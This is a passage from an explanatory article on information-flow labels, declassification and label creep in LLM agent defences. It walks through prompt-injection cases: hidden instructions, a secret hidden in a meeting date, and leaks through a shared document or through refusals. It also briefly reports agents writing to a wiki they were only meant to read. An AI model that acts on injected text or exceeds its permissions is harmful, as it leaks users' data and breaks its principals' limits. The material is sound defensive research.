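The difference matters if Ana tells her agent to send Ben the calendar if Chloe earns over 60,000 and the playbook otherwise. Ben may read both files. If the agent sends the chosen file from a variable that has only the file's own label, the email passes the reader rule either way. But if Ben knows about the instruction, he can tell from the file he receives whether Chloe earns over 60,000. Ten such choices could identify one value among 1,024.

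Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would forbid the agent from taking almost any action visible to outsiders once it had read anything secret. *SPA* (2026) describes a system in which a step's label includes the label of the condition that led to it, so both emails would have the label {Ana} and the code would stop them. Timing and the size of network messages can also reveal information, and explicit secrecy doesn't cover either.

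The guarantee also does not make an answer true. In one AgentDojo attack, a hidden instruction gets the agent to praise a particular place to the user. The policies allow this because the agent takes no forbidden action and leaks nothing.

FIDES and CaMeL both assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. If an attacker writes a tool's description, or the tool sends data somewhere it doesn't declare, the labels give no protection. The labels also have to be correct. Costa and colleagues labelled an email as readable only by its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. In Microsoft's prototype for GitHub, files from private code repositories count as trusted, so an instruction that a malicious colleague hid in one would also count as trusted.

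Missing labels may be the more common problem. Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that FIDES treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. If that tool reads the salary table, the agent can send the contents anywhere. *APPA* (2026) describes a safer design that marks results from unlabeled tools as unknown.

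The release describes three confidentiality labels: public, private and user identity, which covers the most sensitive personal data. These labels can keep the salary table out of a public post, but they can't give Ben and Chloe different access to it. Setting access per person requires reader sets, which Microsoft supports in a separate prototype for MCP tools.

### Can a permitted message hide a secret?

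Bhatt and colleagues object that an attacker can get around CaMeL's policies by disguising a secret as something harmless. In their example, an email contains a hidden request for a confidential revenue figure. The assistant follows its normal plan of looking up relevant material and drafting a reply, but the reply suggests a meeting on 7 May because the revenue was 7 million.

This defeats any policy that judges a message by its wording, but not a strict reader rule. If Ben sent the email and only Ana may read the revenue document, the reply has the label {Ana}, and the code won't send it to Ben whether it states the figure, hides it in a date or leaves it out. Ben can receive a text only if he may read everything that went into it, so the text can't encode a secret from the input. This holds only if nobody has fine-tuned the model on documents closed to Ben, because the context label covers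 what the model reads, not what it learned in training.

Bhatt and colleagues don't specify which policies they mean. CaMeL records who may read each value, so a company could write the strict rule for it.

The objection does work against the policy that Costa and colleagues used for email in their AgentDojo tests. That policy allows an email that passes either the reader rule or the trust rule, and its trust rule checks only whether the decision to send was trusted, not whether the body was. Suppose Ana tells the agent to answer Ben's email with anything useful from her files. The planner never reads Ben's email, so the context stays trusted. The second model reads it together with the revenue document and hides the figure in the reply. The reply fails the reader rule but passes the trust rule, so the code sends it. The paper's general trust rule would stop the reply because it requires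 every part of the call, including the body, to be trusted.

Under the strict reader rule, Ben can still influence only which permitted file the agent sends him. Adding the trust rule makes this much harder. His email can affect the choice only if information from it reaches the planner. Opening the email would make the context untrusted, while a fixed-format answer would give Ben only a few bits of influence.

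## How can labels be kept from blocking everything?

An agent's context label is the join of the labels on everything it has read, so it can only get stricter. One restricted file can therefore block most of the agent's later work, a problem known as label creep.

Suppose Ana asks her agent to prepare for a sales meeting. The agent should choose a date, look up the sales team's pay for her own notes, send Ben a summary of the forecast and tell Chloe the date.

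| Step | Context label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the holiday calendar | {Ana, Ben, Chloe} | Allowed |
| 2. Read the salary table | {Ana} | Allowed |
| 3. Read the forecast | {Ana} | Allowed |
| 4. Email Ben a summary of the forecast | {Ana} | Blocked |
| 5. Tell Chloe the date | {Ana} | Blocked |

Ben may read the forecast and Chloe may read the calendar, so neither message needs to include anything its recipient isn't allowed to see. The code blocks both because it can't rule out that a salary influenced their content. A company whose permissible messages are blocked every day will probably switch the checks off, so the remedies matter for security as well as convenience.

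### Writing the answer again from fewer documents

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, look for documents that an answer didn't need. The model first answers from its full context. A program then tries looser labels. For each one, it keeps only the documents which that label permits and measures how well the model predicts the same answer from those alone. If C is the full context, S the smaller one and y the answer, the program accepts S if

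perplexity(y | S) − perplexity(y | C) ≤ λ,

where λ is a tolerance that the developer sets. The model then answers again from S, and the program returns only this second answer, with the label of S.

Suppose the agent's summary for Ben has a perplexity of 1.20 with all three documents and 1.25 without the salary table. The increase is within the tolerance of 0.2, so the program leaves the table out. The model then rewrites the summary using only the calendar and the forecast, and the new version has the label {Ana, Ben}. If the first version had quoted Ben's salary, its perplexity without the table might be 3, and the summary would keep the label {Ana}.

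The program only estimates which documents mattered, and a prompt injection could mislead it. A wrong estimate can make the new answer worse, but it can't reveal anyone's salary, because the model writes that answer without the salary table. The looser label is therefore guaranteed to be right for the new answer.

A little information can still leak, as it can with explicit secrecy, because the choice of S depended on the full context. If Ben knows what Ana asked for, he may learn something merely from receiving the email.

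The tests used the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which are now old. In the hardest search, each question came with 14 documents that all had different labels, giving 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations. The program found exactly the right documents for 86% of questions with either model. Asking the model which documents it had used gave the right answer for 2% of questions with the smaller model and 13% with the larger one.

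Siddiqui and colleagues also wrote 40 agent conversations, in 20 of which the answer didn't need the untrusted document. The program loosened the label in 17 of those 20 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. It did worse on news articles, where a looser label was possible for 647 questions and the program found it for 57% of them with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. About a fifth of the labels it loosened were too loose, so the second answer lacked a document it needed.

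With two labels, such as trusted and untrusted, the method needs one extra check and a second answer. It can need many more checks when the labels are reader sets, and in the worst case the number doubles with each added document. If the recipients are known from the start, the system can apply the all-participants rule instead of searching. The method is most useful for text whose readers are not yet known, such as a saved answer or an email that someone may forward.

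### Measuring how much each input matters

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, June 2026) describes a method that doesn't require the model to write the answer again. It calculates how far small random changes to the embeddings of one stretch of the input would shift the model's probabilities for the next token. In the paper's example, an applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The instruction contributed 82 bits to the agent's recommendation, compared with 27 bits from the company's hiring criteria and 16 from everything else.

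If τ is the size of the changes and m₁, m₂ and so on measure how strongly the output reacts to changes in each independent direction, the flow in bits is

½ × [log₂(1 + τm₁) + log₂(1 + τm₂) + …].

A direction that doesn't affect the output adds nothing. A computer-checked proof shows that this formula understates the true flow by at most an error that shrinks faster than τ as the changes get smaller.

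That proof covers only tiny changes around the actual text, but a secret salary could have been a completely different number, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a looser label is safe. The working system also estimates the flow from a few random probes. Someone then has to decide how many bits are too many, or let another model judge whether the flow was harmful.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, identify a more serious weakness, which is that the measure nearly vanishes when the model is certain of its answer. For a choice between two words, it shrinks in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. Suppose Ana asks whether Chloe earns more than 60,000, and the model answers "no" with 99.9% certainty. Then p(1 − p) is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for an even choice. The salary table determined the answer, but its score is 250 times lower than it would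 be if the model were undecided and reacted to the table just as strongly. Such certainty is common. In one model they tested, about one output in five left less than 1% of the probability to other tokens.

Štorek and colleagues tested how well GIF separated runs that broke a rule from runs that didn't, using six open models and a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the 50 highest-ranked tokens, GIF averaged 0.91 and 0.92 on two benchmarks of prompt injection, but only 0.75 on a benchmark of private information. The private-information score matters most for permissions, and even in that test the researchers gave the scoring program the information about which tokens were private.

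GIF is more convincing as a way to help another model. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, received only the three pieces of text that had most influenced each action. On the two prompt-injection benchmarks, it matched GPT-5.5, which received the whole record, at less than an eightieth of the cost.

Sightline, published in November, instead uses the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Models often attend to text they don't use, so the program learns from labelled examples which kinds of attention indicate use. It sets its threshold to miss no more than a chosen share of real flows. With that share set at 1%, it missed about 1% in tests on four models and removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels. Each check took 0.2 seconds or less. When Xu and colleagues used it in an agent with information-flow control, it removed about half of the label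 creep and let no attack through.

A known error rate is an improvement, but if restricted documents influence 1,000 answers, about ten could still lose a label they need. The limit is also an average that holds only if new requests resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker will try to make sure they don't. There may also be less to gain from removing unneeded labels than the term "label creep" suggests. In these tests, which used model calls from ordinary open-source programs, only 12% to 14% of inputs had no effect on the output.

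GIF and Sightline could be safer as the first step of the approach in the previous section. Siddiqui and colleagues note that other estimates of influence can replace theirs. Either method could be used to choose what to leave out, and the model would then write the answer again without it. This requires an extra answer, but a company that wants to enforce access lists should probably accept that.

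### Reading restricted files last

The cheapest remedy is to change the order of the steps. Ana's agent could finish the whole task like this:

1. Read the holiday calendar.
2. Tell Chloe the date.
3. Read the forecast.
4. Email Ben the summary.
5. Read the salary table.

Each message now goes out while the context label still includes its recipient. This doesn't help if a message needs something from the restricted file, or if Ana thinks of another email afterwards.

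Prudentia, the agent from Kolluri and colleagues, also delays a risky step, in this case opening untrusted text rather than confidential files. The text stays hidden until the agent writes down why it needs it and which actions will follow. The agent can then ask the user to endorse the text, which marks it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals, but one careless click then covers all ten jobs, including any that an attacker added.

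Kolluri and colleagues measure how often an agent needs human approval. The human-in-the-loop load is the total number of approvals required across all completed tasks, and TCR@k is the share of tasks that the agent completes with at most k approvals. Suppose an agent completes three of four tasks, with 0, 1 and 4 approvals. Its load is 5, its TCR@0 is 25% and its TCR@1 is 50%. With no limit on approvals, it completes 75% of the tasks.

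On AgentDojo with o3-mini, the load was 48.2 for the plain agent, 32.4 with labels added, and 18.8 with FIDES. With o4-mini, the load was 36.8 for FIDES and 19.2 for Prudentia, though Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). An agent can lower its load by failing the tasks that need the most approvals, so part of the difference in load may not be a real improvement.

In a second test, the agents had to comment on or upvote posts on simulated websites. Prudentia needed no approvals, because it could do these tasks without reading what other people had written.

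### Who may loosen a label?

Sometimes Ben needs a fact from the contract, and neither a new order nor a second draft will help. In that case, someone with authority over the contract, who may not be Ana, has to declassify it.

Kolluri and colleagues left a general declassification option out of Prudentia because whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation. Their agent instead asks for approval of a specific tool call, which is much narrower. If Ana approves one email to Ben, he gets only that email, whereas if she relabelled the whole contract, he could get anything the agent later wrote from it.

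People tire of approving things, and letting a model decide would spare them the work, but Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build a provable defence on such a component. They compare it to building computer security on a memory-protection switch that only works some of the time.

The agent's own model is an especially poor judge, because it decides within a conversation that the outsider helps to write. Shim and colleagues tested disguised requests, including a shared document with a blank section for the agent's notes. An agent can even leak information by refusing to act. If someone asks it to tidy a list of real and invented facts, the entries it won't delete are probably the real ones.

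FlowSeal, a system from September 2026, uses ordinary code to intercept outgoing tool calls and label private records by source. When deciding whether to release an output requires a judgement about meaning, the code calls a separate model to compare the output with the protected records. This model never receives the conversation, so outsiders can't manipulate it through what they say there.

FlowSeal reduced leaks through the shared-document trick from 52.2% to 0.5%. In a test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the list trick worked 34.7% of the time against an earlier defence and never against FlowSeal.

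A check like this could undo much of the label creep in Ana's task. The separate model would compare the salary table with "The meeting is on Tuesday", find nothing in common and allow the message to go to Chloe. But the looser label would again be an estimate. The model could also miss clues because it doesn't see the conversation. If it sees only a revenue figure of 7 million and a draft suggesting a meeting on 7 May, as in the example from Bhatt and colleagues, it has little basis for blocking the draft.

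Shim and colleagues don't try to defend against prompt injection, so FlowSeal is better evidence about persuasion and accidents than about deliberately hidden messages. A company could let a model loosen some labels and use code to stop it from loosening others. If the salary table's label is one the model can't loosen, someone will have to tell Chloe about the meeting another way.

### Labels in memory and files

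Starting a new conversation clears the context label. This is safe only if everything carried over from the old conversation keeps its label. Many agents now keep notes and files between conversations, and if a note about salaries loses its label, the agent can send it to Ben the next day.

*SPA* (August 2026) describes an agent that stores each result as a value, its label and a short description. When the user makes a new request, the planning model sees only the descriptions. It writes a complete plan, and code checks the labels throughout the plan before any tool runs. A stored value enters the new task only if the plan retrieves it, and it keeps its old label.

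Suppose the agent saves an invoice on Monday that contains a criminal's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay the invoice they discussed yesterday. The planner can find the invoice from its description without reading any hidden instructions in it. The account number is still untrusted, so the code rejects the payment.

The code would also reject a genuine invoice from outside the company, which helps explain why fewer tasks were completed with the label checks on. The share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, and from 62.5% to 35.3% in a version where tasks ran over several requests. Attacks succeeded in 0% and 0.2% of cases, respectively. A rejected plan also ends the request, because a planner that could keep revising might eventually find an unsafe plan that passes.

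Hiding the stored values alone rarely kept the agent from retrieving an earlier result that a later request needed. It retrieved the result in 95.4% of cases without label checks and 89.9% with them. If several people share an assistant, the system should also filter the descriptions by reader. From "Chloe's salary, fetched for Ana", Ben could learn that the assistant had looked up Chloe's salary for Ana, even if he couldn't see the amount.

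FLOWSH, the shell from Kim and colleagues (November 2026), stores labels with the files themselves. A label stays in place when someone renames the file or the agent starts a new conversation, and the agent's commands can't change it. When a command modifies a file, the file's label becomes

old label ⊕ command's label,

where the command's label already covers the conversation and everything the command used.

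Label creep can therefore continue for as long as a file exists. If the agent adds a line about salaries to its notes on Monday, the notes get the label {Ana}. Every later conversation in which the agent reads the notes gets that label too, even if the agent has since deleted the line. It would be better to keep separate notes for each set of readers, so that a line about salaries doesn't restrict the agent's notes about sales.

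FLOWSH also overestimates what a command used. It counts a file as read as soon as the command opens it, and it gives the whole file one label. It also gives one label to everything from the same web address, including all of GitHub. These errors cause unnecessary blocks, but they don't leak data.

Even a request to view a web page counts as sending data, because the page's address can contain a secret. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to only read the web wrote to a public wiki.

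If a command's file changes break the policy, the user has to accept or reject them all, since saving only some could leave the files inconsistent. After a blocked network request, the agent has to ask for approval and run the command again.

FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office task than a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer. Its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower on the office tasks and 9.7 points lower on Terminal-Bench. The reduction in approvals is probably worth the lower completion rate for a company whose employees would otherwise approve commands all day.
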